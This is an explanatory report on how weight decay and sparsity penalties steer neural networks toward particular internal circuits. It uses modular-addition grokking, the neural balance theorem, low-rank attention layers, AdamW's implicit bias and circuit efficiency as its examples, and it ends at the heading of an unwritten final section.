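# How regularisation and sparsity shape the circuits neural networks learn

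## Background: many mechanisms can fit the same data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function's outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks have so many weights that many different settings match the examples equally well. Some settings in effect store a list of the right answers, while others compute the rule behind the answers and so also work on inputs outside the training set. Regularisation is anything in training that favours some of these settings over others, most often a penalty on large weights. Sparsity means that most of a network's weights, or most of its units on any one input, are zero. Researchers have used both since around 1990 to get networks that do better on new data. More recently they have begun to study the mechanisms inside trained networks, which raises the question of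 what determines which mechanism training produces when several fit the training data.

### Networks, losses and circuits

A network computes in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In a classification task, the last layer gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the logits into probabilities and averages the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability over the training examples. This loss never quite reaches zero, because even when every training answer is correct, larger logits on the correct answers still lower it.

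Gradient descent reduces the loss L in small steps. It computes the gradient ∇L, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves the weights w downhill, with a learning rate η that sets the step size:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples. Neither procedure uses examples outside the training set, so neither guarantees that the trained network will generalise, meaning that it also gives right answers on those examples. The standard measure of generalisation is the gap between training error and test error.

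Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the word "circuit" for a mechanism inside a network in *Zoom In*, defining it as "a computational subgraph of a neural network". Such a subgraph consists of features, such as a neuron that responds to curves, and the weighted connections between them. In an image classifier, they traced how detectors for eyes, snout and fur feed a detector for dog heads. A recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keeps the subgraph definition but allows the nodes to be whole layers as well as single features. Work on training often uses the word more loosely, to mean any part of a network that produces a given behaviour, together with the computation that part performs. This looser sense is enough for most of this report.

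Speaking of *the* circuit for a behaviour can be misleading. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits in the same small network that each reproduced its behaviour, and several defensible interpretations of a single circuit.

### A test problem: addition modulo 113

In modular addition, or clock arithmetic, you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. For example, 100 plus 50 is 37 modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to check every one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the task as a canonical problem for studying how networks learn.

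The best-known version is due to Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. One way to fit the training pairs is a table with 3,830 stored answers, which is useless for the other 8,900 or so. The other way is a rule, and by taking the trained network apart Nanda and colleagues worked out which rule it had learned:

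1. The first layer places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the sine and cosine of the angle θa, where θ = 2πk/113.
2. The middle layers add the two angles with the school identities for sums, such as cos θ(a+b) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos θ(a+b−c), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the next-best answer (1 versus 0.998). The network therefore adds up several frequencies, which all peak together only at the right answer. In the main run there were five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Removing any one of them from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the trained network uses the rule and that the remnants of other mechanisms slightly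 hurt its performance.

Networks can implement the rule itself in more than one way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks of similar structure often learn different algorithms for the same task, and that the algorithm learned can change abruptly as the network's width or the strength of its attention layers varies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these variants share one abstract algorithm. For most purposes, it is more useful to divide circuits into two broader families, memorising and generalising, as Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) do in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Both families fit the training data, and the paper compares them by efficiency, the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given size of weights.

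### Three measures of size

"Size of weights" can mean several things. Take the weight vector (3, 0, −4, 0):

- L0 counts the nonzero entries: 2.
- L1 adds up the absolute values: 3 + 4 = 7.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of squares: √(9 + 16) = 5.

The vector (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) also has an L2 of 5, but its L1 is 10 and its L0 is 4. A penalty on L2 is the same for both vectors, whereas a penalty on L1 or L0 is smaller for the first vector, which contains zeros. Halving every weight halves L1 and L2 but doesn't change L0. A network's parameter norm is a single number that measures the size of all its weights together, and it is the L2 norm unless otherwise specified.

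### Weight decay

The most common way to keep weights small is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

Here λ sets the strength of weight decay. Adding an L2 penalty to the loss gives the same update. If training minimises L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm, the penalty adds λw to the gradient, so each step subtracts an extra ηλw, where η is the learning rate. Weight decay and an L2 penalty are therefore equivalent under plain gradient descent, and many papers use the names interchangeably.

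They come apart under Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. A penalty in the loss goes through the same division. Suppose two weights have the same value, but the typical gradient is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other. With a small λ, the penalty then pulls the second weight towards zero a hundred times as hard as the first. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no single penalty strength can repair this mismatch. Their remedy, AdamW, applies Adam's division to the gradient of the loss alone and decays all weights at the same rate:

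w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

In this formula, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On image-recognition tasks, the change cut Adam's test error by 15% in relative terms.

AdamW is now the usual optimiser for large models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value for language models. Nanda and colleagues used λ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.001, so each step removes 0.1% of every weight. A weight that received no gradient from the loss would halve in about 690 steps. Arguments about the plain squared norm apply to AdamW only approximately, because AdamW does not exactly minimise a loss with an L2 penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that, in a simplified case with fixed scaling factors, it minimises a loss that penalises weights with large typical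 gradients more heavily.

### Early arguments for small weights

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) traces the L2 penalty to Tikhonov's 1943 work on problems without a unique stable solution. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) was one of the first systematic studies of the penalty in neural networks. A toy case shows its main point. Suppose a linear network has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2). On the new input (1, 0), these three solutions give 5, 0 and 1.

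These solutions fit the training example equally well. Krogh and Hertz proved that, in a linear network, an arbitrarily small weight decay is enough to determine which one training reaches. The part of the weight vector that the data do not constrain decays to zero, so training ends at the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm, which here is (1, 2). They also showed that this choice is the best one on average. A small L1 penalty would instead lead to (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values and uses one weight rather than two.

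In non-linear networks, the weight settings that fit the data perfectly form curved valleys, which may be disconnected. A small weight decay picks the point of smallest norm in whichever valley training has reached. Krogh and Hertz could not prove that this is the best choice, and defended it on philosophical grounds as the solution "that Ockham would probably have chosen". In their experiment, a network of about 8,400 weights learned to pronounce English words. Weight decay clearly lowered its squared error on unseen words, while the share of wrong sounds fell less.

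Others tried to define "simple". Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, penalised network complexity with a term inspired by description length, the number of bits needed to specify something. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, made the connection to weight decay explicit. In their setup, a sender must transmit the training answers to someone who has only the inputs, and can do so by sending a network's weights and corrections for its errors. If both parties agree beforehand to code the weights using a bell curve of fixed width centred on zero, the number of bits needed for a weight grows with its square, and minimising the length of the whole message amounts to ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp considered this code crude because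 it uses the same precision for every weight, including those that could be very imprecise without harm.

### Networks that fit random labels

A neural network can generalise even when neither its architecture nor an explicit penalty prevents it from memorising its training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An image classifier with 1.65 million weights and no explicit regularisation reached 100% accuracy on the training images and about 86% on test images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was about 10%, which is chance. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95% of the random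 labels.

With true labels, weight decay raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75% to 86.03%. The same classifier still fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay, although AlexNet, an older design, did not. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the puzzle that the set of functions such a network can learn is not simple, yet the network generalises well.

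A network that can memorise 100% of random labels could presumably have memorised the true ones too. If it generalises, the reason must be which of the many perfect fits training reaches, and the optimiser may partly determine this without any penalty. Zhang and colleagues pointed to linear models, where SGD by itself finds a solution of small norm. In the toy case above, gradient descent from zero weights only adds multiples of the input (1, 2), so it ends at (1, 2) without weight decay. This built-in preference is called implicit regularisation. It is much harder to establish whether it works the same way in deep networks, and we can learn little about a network's internal mechanism from its accuracy alone.

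### Grokking

Small arithmetic tasks can show the two kinds of solution within a single training run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. When they trained on half of the division table, accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. They called this late jump grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' modulo-113 task, it comes after around 10,000 passes through the training data, and it appeared from all five random starting points they plotted. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules.

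The delay before a network generalises depends strongly on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing another 1% of the data increased the median delay by 40–50%. On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks Power and colleagues trained only memorised, even with 95% of the entries used for training.

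Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed on the permutation task, compared with most of the other training variants they tested. Decay towards the network's random starting weights also helped, but less than decay towards zero. They took this to mean that near-zero weights suit such tasks, but that this explains only part of the benefit. The evidence on whether a penalty is necessary is mixed. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking on their task without weight decay or some other regulariser, but the million-step division run that made grokking famous used plain Adam with no weight decay.

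## How a penalty on squared weights favours few neurons and low rank

In linear regression, an L2 penalty makes weights smaller but almost never makes them zero. For a single weight w with loss ½(w − s)², where s is positive, the minimum without a penalty is at w = s. An L2 penalty of (λ/2)w² moves the minimum to s/(1 + λ), which is never zero. An L1 penalty of λ|w| instead moves it to s − λ, or to zero once λ reaches s.

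L1 and L2 penalties affect small weights differently because their slopes near zero differ. Suppose raising a weight from zero to a tiny value δ lowers the unpenalised loss by about sδ, where s > 0. The L1 penalty rises by λδ, which outweighs this reduction if λ > s. The L2 penalty rises by only λδ²/2, which is smaller than the reduction when δ is small enough.

In a neural network, however, the same L2 penalty can switch off whole neurons. In *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, Parhi and Nowak (2023) trace this to a property of the most common units. An early version of the result appeared in 1998, but it became well known only after researchers rediscovered it in 2015.

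### Balancing a neuron's input and output weights

A ReLU neuron replaces negative values with zero, so with input weights w and output weights v, it contributes v · max(0, w·x) to the next layer. Doubling w and halving v leaves this contribution unchanged because max(0, 2z) = 2 max(0, z), a property called homogeneity. If the neuron also has a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum, the bias must double along with w. We assume for now that the penalty excludes biases.

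The rescaling does change the penalty, ½(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²). If the two norms are 8 and 1, the penalty is 32.5. Rescaling keeps their product at 8, and the penalty is smallest when both norms equal √8, where it is 8. In general, multiplying w by γ and dividing v by γ gives

½(γ²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/γ²),

which is smallest at γ² = ‖v‖/‖w‖, where it equals ‖w‖‖v‖. So the cheapest way to implement a neuron costs the product of its two norms. At any minimum of the penalised loss, every ReLU neuron must have input and output weights of equal norm, since otherwise a rescaling would lower the penalty for free. Parhi and Nowak call this the neural balance theorem, and it holds for any architecture that contains such units.

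Since rescaling doesn't change the network's output, we can set the norm of each neuron's input weights to 1 and put all of its strength into its output weights, v. For a network with one hidden layer, the penalty then becomes the sum of the unsquared norms ‖v‖ over all neurons, which acts like an L1 penalty across neurons. A neuron stays at zero unless switching it on lowers the loss by more than λ per unit of strength. Within a neuron, the penalty still uses the L2 norm, which spreads strength over many weights. We should therefore expect few active neurons, but each may still have many connections.

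Training does not reach this balance without a penalty. Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Without a penalty, gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² constant for every neuron, so the neuron with norms 8 and 1 keeps its difference of 63. An L2 penalty shrinks both squared norms at the same proportional rate, so the difference decays as e^(−2λt). According to *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization* (2026), when weights are written as products of factors that start out large, gradient descent alone does not make the products sparse. Explicit weight decay does, because it pulls every factor towards zero unless the gradient of the loss opposes it.

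### Longer chains

The effect gets stronger with depth. Take a path through L layers with one weight per layer, and let w be its strength, the product of those weights. The penalty on the path is half the sum of the squared weights. For a given strength, it is smallest when all the weights have the same size, |w|^(1/L), which gives

(L/2)|w|^(2/L).

Now compare one path of strength 8 with eight separate parallel paths of strength 1, which together have the same effect:

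| Layers | One path of strength 8 | Eight paths of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 16 |

With two layers, the single path and the eight weak paths have the same total penalty. With three layers, the single path needs three weights of 2 and has a penalty of 6, while the eight weak paths have a penalty of 1.5 each, or 12 in total. As L grows, |w|^(2/L) approaches 1 for any nonzero path strength w, so the penalty comes close to counting paths, as L0 does.

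The formula assumes that no two paths share a weight. In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) made this exactly true by replacing every weight in a network with a product of D factors. They proved that an L2 penalty on the factors has the same local and global minima as a penalty on the sum of |w|^(2/D) over the original weights. But training does not always find a sparse minimum. A small image classifier with four factors per weight did not become sparse when the learning rate was too small. One trained at a high rate generalised equally well with 99.4% of its weights at zero.

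In ordinary ReLU networks, paths do share weights, and there is no such simple formula. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, study the smallest L2 penalty at which a network of depth L can represent a given function, again leaving out the biases. This representation cost measures weight size, not program length, though theorists have linked the two. Multiplying the function by α multiplies its representation cost by |α|^(2/L), the same exponent as in the path formula. Doubling the output of a six-layer network raises the cost by only 26%.

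Ongie and Parhi also proved that, in networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, the average of two functions that each have a penalty of 1 can have a penalty above 1. They further proved that, with N training examples, some minimum of the penalised loss needs at most N² neurons per hidden layer, however wide the network is. This bound is loose, since it would allow almost 15 million neurons per layer for the 3,830 training pairs in Nanda and colleagues' addition task.

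### Duplicate neurons and the role of biases

Because of the tie in the two-layer case, the penalty does nothing to merge duplicate neurons. *Nonconvex Penalization for Sparse Neural Networks* (Pieper and Petrosyan, 2020) shows that splitting a neuron into two near-copies that divide its output weight between them leaves the L1 penalty on output weights unchanged, while the small difference between the copies may fit the data slightly better. When Pieper and Petrosyan fitted a curve to 5,000 noisy points, the L1 penalty left clusters of near-identical neurons with tiny output weights. The L2 penalty on all weights has the same problem, because the best solutions under the L1 penalty are also best under the L2 penalty. They instead use a concave penalty such as log(1 + γz)/γ, where z is the size of a neuron's output weight and γ sets the curvature. This penalty is larger for two halves of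 an output weight than for the whole, and it substantially reduced the number of neurons without making the fit worse.

So in a two-layer network, the most we can expect from an L2 penalty is few *distinct* neurons. Whether we get even that depends on the biases. In a network with a single input x, each neuron computes a · max(0, wx + b), which puts a kink in the graph at x = −b/w. Suppose the data are the four points (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). One neuron fits them perfectly:

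max(0, x).

So do two neurons with kinks in different places:

½ max(0, x + 1) + ½ max(0, x − 1).

If the penalty excludes biases, each neuron adds |a||w| to it. Both solutions have a penalty of 1, as do infinitely many others, including smooth curves that would need infinitely many neurons. If the penalty includes biases, each neuron adds |a|√(w² + b²). The single neuron still has a penalty of 1, but the pair's penalty rises to about 1.41.

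Where both neurons are active, together they compute the same thing as one neuron whose weight-and-bias vector is the sum of theirs. That sum is shorter than the two vectors' combined length unless they point the same way, so merging the neurons reduces the penalty. Without the biases, the vectors are the numbers ½ and ½, which point the same way, so merging makes no difference.

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, proved a general version for networks with one input and one hidden layer. They leave any straight-line part of the function unpenalised, so a function's penalty is its total change in slope. If the penalty includes biases, each change in slope at position x is multiplied by √(1 + x²). With this weighting, exactly one function fits the data with the smallest penalty, and it has at most n − 1 kinks for n data points.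 It is also guaranteed to have the fewest kinks possible unless the data contain a run of six or more points that all bend the same way, and the paper gives a counterexample with such a run. For classification into two classes, the guarantee of fewest kinks holds without this condition.

Boursier and Flammarion trained networks with 200 hidden neurons on a small data set. When the penalty included the biases, the learned function had two kinks, the minimum needed to fit the data. When the penalty left them out, the kinks were scattered and part of the curve was almost smooth. With small initial weights, both versions gave sparse functions, which they attribute to an implicit regularisation of the biases by gradient descent. It is unclear how much of this carries over to networks with many inputs, where they expect the minimum-norm solution to be very hard to characterise. They also say it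 is unclear whether this kind of sparsity helps generalisation.

### From few neurons to low rank

Some parts of a network multiply two weight matrices with no activation function in between. We can think of the product W = AB as a set of independent channels. Each channel reads one direction of the input, multiplies it by a strength called a singular value, and writes the result along one direction of the output. The rank of W is the number of channels with nonzero strength. For a given W, the smallest possible value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) is the sum of its singular values, known as the nuclear norm. An L2 penalty on A and B therefore acts like an L1 penalty on the channel strengths, and it can remove weak channels completely.

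*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) derives this effect for a simple linear network. If fitting the data requires a channel of strength s, the product of two matrices learns a strength of s − λ, or zero if λ is larger than s, whereas a single matrix learns s/(1 + λ). These formulas are the same as those for L1 and L2 penalties on a single weight, respectively. For example, if five channels have strengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and λ = 0.4, the product keeps three channels, with strengths 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, whereas the single matrix keeps all five, with strengths from 0.14 to 0.71. The paper also proves that, under gradient flow with bounded weights, the L2 penalty on the factors approaches the nuclear norm of the product exponentially fast, so the pressure towards low rank can begin long before training converges.

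With L matrices in a row, the penalty depends on the sum of the singular values of their product, each raised to the power 2/L. This sum approaches the rank as L grows. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) adds a correction that depends on the logarithms of the singular values. The correction matters because the rank is constant almost everywhere, so the rank alone would give gradient descent no slope to follow. The theory is less complete for networks with activation functions between the matrices. According to *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025), a similar low-rank effect occurs in very deep networks under specific conditions.

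### Attention layers

Transformers contain products of this kind in their attention layers, which move information between the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text. The layer computes a query vector from one token and a key vector from another, and their inner product is a score that determines how much the first token draws on the second. This score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. The information the layer moves likewise depends on the value and projection matrices only through their product. Weight decay on these matrices should therefore lower the rank of both products.

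Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on a language model with 125 million weights, varying the decay in the attention layers. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of the total, and this share fell in both products as decay increased. The effect on performance was small. With a decay of 0.25 in the other layers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.63 without decay in the attention layers, 11.52 with a decay of 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25, so some pressure towards low rank seems to help slightly, but more starts to undo the gain.

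They also examined the published weights of the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. Corresponding rows of its query and key matrices have almost equal norms, and the L2 penalty on each pair of matrices nearly equals the nuclear norm of their product. This is good evidence that large models reach the balanced state, but it doesn't show how many channels they lost.

Weight decay pushes attention towards low rank, but later measurements suggest that the usual amount is too weak to have much effect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained OLMo-2 models with about a billion weights at different strengths of decay. At the usual value of 0.1, the query-key and value-projection products both had nearly full rank. At 1.0, the rank of the query-key product was roughly halved, while the value-projection product stayed close to full rank.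 In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product barely changed up to a decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with performance.

### Other units and normalisation layers

The balance argument needs homogeneous units. The sigmoid, an older activation function, is not homogeneous, because doubling its input from 1 to 2 raises its output only from 0.73 to 0.88. Scaling up a sigmoid neuron's input weights therefore changes what the neuron computes, and no change in the output weights can fully undo this. Many recent language models use gated units, which multiply one weighted sum by a smooth function of another, the gate. The result is proportional to the first sum, so that sum's weights still balance against the output weights, but the gate's weights do not. The argument about attention doesn't depend on the activation function, because there is none between the matrices.

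Normalisation layers are a bigger problem because they rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights that feed into one by the same factor does not change the network's output. The penalty on those weights can then shrink towards zero without changing the function, and it no longer favours one function over another. Weight decay still matters there, but mainly because it changes the effective learning rate, the size of each step relative to the size of the weights. In most transformers, normalisation comes before the query and key matrices rather than after them, so the low-rank argument still holds, except in models that also normalise the queries and keys.

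### What AdamW minimises

The attention experiments used AdamW, and its decay is not equivalent to an L2 penalty. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, found out what it does instead in an idealised case. Suppose AdamW uses the whole training set at every step, the learning rate never rises but the steps still add up to infinity, and Adam averages squared gradients over at least as long a period as gradients. If the weights then converge, they converge to a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimising the original loss subject to

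‖w‖∞ ≤ 1/λ.

The L∞ norm on the left is the largest absolute value of any weight, so AdamW keeps every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ and otherwise minimises the loss without a penalty.

Adam divides each gradient by its typical size. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size, Adam moves the weight by about η per step, however small the gradient is. Decay pulls it back by ηλ|w|. The two cancel when |w| = 1/λ, so the weight can't grow past this limit. Below the limit, even a tiny gradient is enough to offset the decay. For example, with the loss ½(w − 3)² and λ = 0.1, gradient descent with weight decay ends at 2.73, but AdamW ends at 3, which is below its limit of 10. With λ = 1, gradient descent ends at 1.5 and AdamW ends at its limit of 1.

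A limit of this kind does not favour sparsity. The earlier example vectors (3, 0, −4, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) have L∞ norms of 4 and 2.5, so the one without zeros fits under a tighter limit. *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026) finds a practical consequence in a 64-unit network that classifies images of digits containing a misleading cue, either a patch in one corner or a faint tint with the same total energy. The two cues pose the same problem for SGD with an L2 penalty but different problems for AdamW.

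Xie and Li's theorem describes where AdamW ends up if it converges, but *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) notes that nobody has established that it does. Language models also train on small random batches and stop well before convergence. The likely reason AdamW still lowers the rank of attention matrices is that, when gradients are noisy, Adam divides its updates mostly by the size of the noise, which changes slowly. AdamW then behaves more like gradient descent with a fixed step size for each weight, the case in which Loshchilov and Hutter derived a weighted L2 penalty. Kobayashi and colleagues likewise showed that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW settles at the same points as an L2-penalised loss with a different λ.

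The strength of the decay seems to determine which description fits better. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) reports experiments on image classifiers whose weights are products of several factors. When the L2 penalty was included in the loss that Adam minimised, more factors gave sparser weights, whether the penalty was weak or strong. Under AdamW, this happened only when decay was strong. With weak decay, the L1 norm of the weights grew more with more factors. The OLMo-2 results fit this pattern, since the rank of the query-key product fell substantially only at a decay well above the usual 0.1.

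## Circuit efficiency: why weight decay can favour the general rule

A penalty on squared weights favours cheap ways of computing a function, but this alone does not tell us whether a stored table or a general rule is cheaper. Varma and colleagues propose an answer for tasks such as modular addition and use it to explain grokking. Their account has three premises:

1. Both memorising and generalising circuits can fit the training data.
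2. Generalising circuits are more efficient, meaning that they need a smaller parameter norm to produce logits of a given size.
3. Training builds generalising circuits more slowly.

Even when every training answer is right, larger logits still lower the loss. The network usually gets them by enlarging its weights, which weight decay penalises. Training settles where these two effects balance, and a more efficient circuit is stronger at that point because it produces larger logits for the same penalty. Early in training, only the memorising circuit has formed. Later, the network can lower its total loss by shifting weight norm from the memorising circuit to the more efficient generalising one, and test accuracy then rises.

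### The two circuits in modular addition

For addition modulo 113, the generalising circuit is the trigonometric rule that Nanda and colleagues found, which scores each candidate answer by summing cosines of several frequencies. If all five frequencies in their main run had equal strength, the right answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.6.

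This rule takes up little of the network. The weights from the 512 middle-layer neurons to the 113 logits could carry up to 113 independent channels. Ten channels, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, reproduce these weights with an error of less than 0.55% of their norm. When Nanda and colleagues removed only these ten channels, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons roughly follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

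Nobody has taken the memorising circuit apart in the same way. Varma and colleagues subtract the part of the logits that follows the trigonometric formula and count the rest as memorisation, though they warn that this tends to understate the memorising circuit. The circuit can also be more than a plain lookup table. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained transformers on modular division and modular addition. Before grokking, the division networks got almost no test pairs right, but the addition networks did much better than chance. The addition networks' accuracy matched the share of test pairs that a network could solve by swapping the two numbers and looking up the answer in its training set.

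### How weight decay divides the strength

Varma and colleagues analyse the competition in a toy model. Let g be the strength of the rule and m the strength of the memoriser, the factors that multiply each circuit's logits. Both circuits give the same logits on the training examples, so the cross-entropy loss depends only on the total, g + m. Suppose that at strength 1 the rule has a norm of 1 and the memoriser a norm of 2. As for the paths in the previous section, a circuit's norm in a k-layer ReLU network without biases grows as its strength to the power 1/k. The penalty is then proportional to

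g^(2/k) + 4m^(2/k).

For a total strength of 1, the penalty comes to:

| k | All in the rule | 80% rule, 20% memoriser | All in the memoriser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 4 |

With k = 1, the 80/20 split gives the lowest possible penalty. Each circuit's penalty grows with the square of its strength, so a small amount of memoriser adds almost no penalty, and the total is lowest when a little more of either circuit would add the same amount (g = 4m). With k = 2, a unit of memoriser always adds four times the penalty of a unit of rule, so the best split gives all the strength to the rule. Varma and colleagues prove that, in general, if k is below 2, each circuit's share is proportional to P^(−2k/(2−k)), where P is its norm at strength 1. If k is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the strength. The weight decay coefficient doesn't affect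 the split in either case, because it multiplies both circuits' penalties equally.

Even a one-layer transformer multiplies several weight matrices in a row, so its k is probably above 2. In that case, the theorem locates the lowest total loss, but gradient descent may not reach it. With k = 3, moving strength from the memoriser to the rule raises the penalty until the rule supplies 1/65 of the total. If the rule still supplies less than this when the memoriser settles, it may never grow.

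Varma and colleagues also simulated training with k = 1.2, for which the theorem gives the rule 89% of the strength. They made each circuit's strength the product of two factors. The gradient on each factor is proportional to the other, so they slowed the rule's growth by starting its second factor at 0.005, compared with 1 for the memoriser. The rule began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. It then replaced the memoriser while the total norm fell, which reproduces grokking. When they gave the rule a norm of 4 rather than 1, it never grew. When both circuits started with the same factors, test loss fell together with training loss, without a delay. The three premises are therefore enough to produce grokking, but the simulation doesn't show that real networks satisfy them, because both of its circuits are fixed lookup tables and training only changes their strengths.

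### Why the rule comes second

Nanda and colleagues followed both circuits through a real training run using two measurements. The loss with only the five key frequencies left in the logits tracks the rule, while the training loss with those frequencies removed tracks how well the rest of the network fits the training answers. During the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised and did not use the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its training and test losses stayed flat, but the training loss without the key frequencies rose, so the network increasingly relied on the rule for answers it already had right. The sum of squared weights fell during this period, then fell much faster between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the remains of the memoriser disappeared and test loss suddenly dropped.

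The rule therefore forms gradually, well before test accuracy jumps, but the memoriser's wrong answers on unseen pairs hide it until then. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) links generalisation to the same clean-up in networks trained by various methods, some of which do not follow the gradient of the loss. It measures the norm that remains in directions where small changes to the weights leave the training outputs unchanged. This norm shrank to averages between 5.3 and 8.5 with the methods that led to grokking, but stayed between 26 and 135 with those that led only to memorising.

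The third premise, that the rule is slower to form, depends on the size of the network. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. They measured how long each size took to generalise, and how long it took to fit random labels carrying the same amount of information. Small networks generalised faster than they could memorise, so they showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Larger networks memorised faster, and a consistent delay began at roughly the size where memorising overtook generalising, though with a systematic offset. By extrapolating both times, Song and Ye predicted that no network size would consistently grok above a modulus of about 168. At moduli of 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

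This is good evidence that the delay comes from competition between two processes. It does not explain why the network takes as long as it does to learn the rule, which Varma and colleagues list as an open question.

### Why memorising gets more expensive

A network that has learned the rule already gives the right answer on a new training example, so its weights don't need to change. A memorising network almost always gets the new example wrong, so it has to store one more answer, which requires a larger weight norm. Nanda and colleagues had sketched the same idea earlier, arguing that the complexity of memorising grows with the training set while the complexity of the rule stays constant, so memorising must eventually become more complex than the rule.

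Varma and colleagues call the crossing point the critical dataset size. To see how it works, suppose that every stored answer adds c² to the memoriser's squared norm. A memoriser of D examples then has norm c√D. If the rule has norm R for the same logits, the two are equally efficient at

D_crit = (R/c)².

In the toy model with k = 1, the rule's share of the strength is D/(D + D_crit), which is a third at half the critical size, half at the critical size and 80% at four times the critical size. With k of 2 or more, the rule's share goes from 0 to 100% as D passes D_crit. In real networks, each extra memorised answer probably doesn't require the same amount of weight. But if the total keeps rising with the dataset, the rule will become more efficient than memorisation, provided the dataset can grow large enough. On a task with few possible inputs, even the complete table may be too small for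 that to happen.

### Testing the predictions

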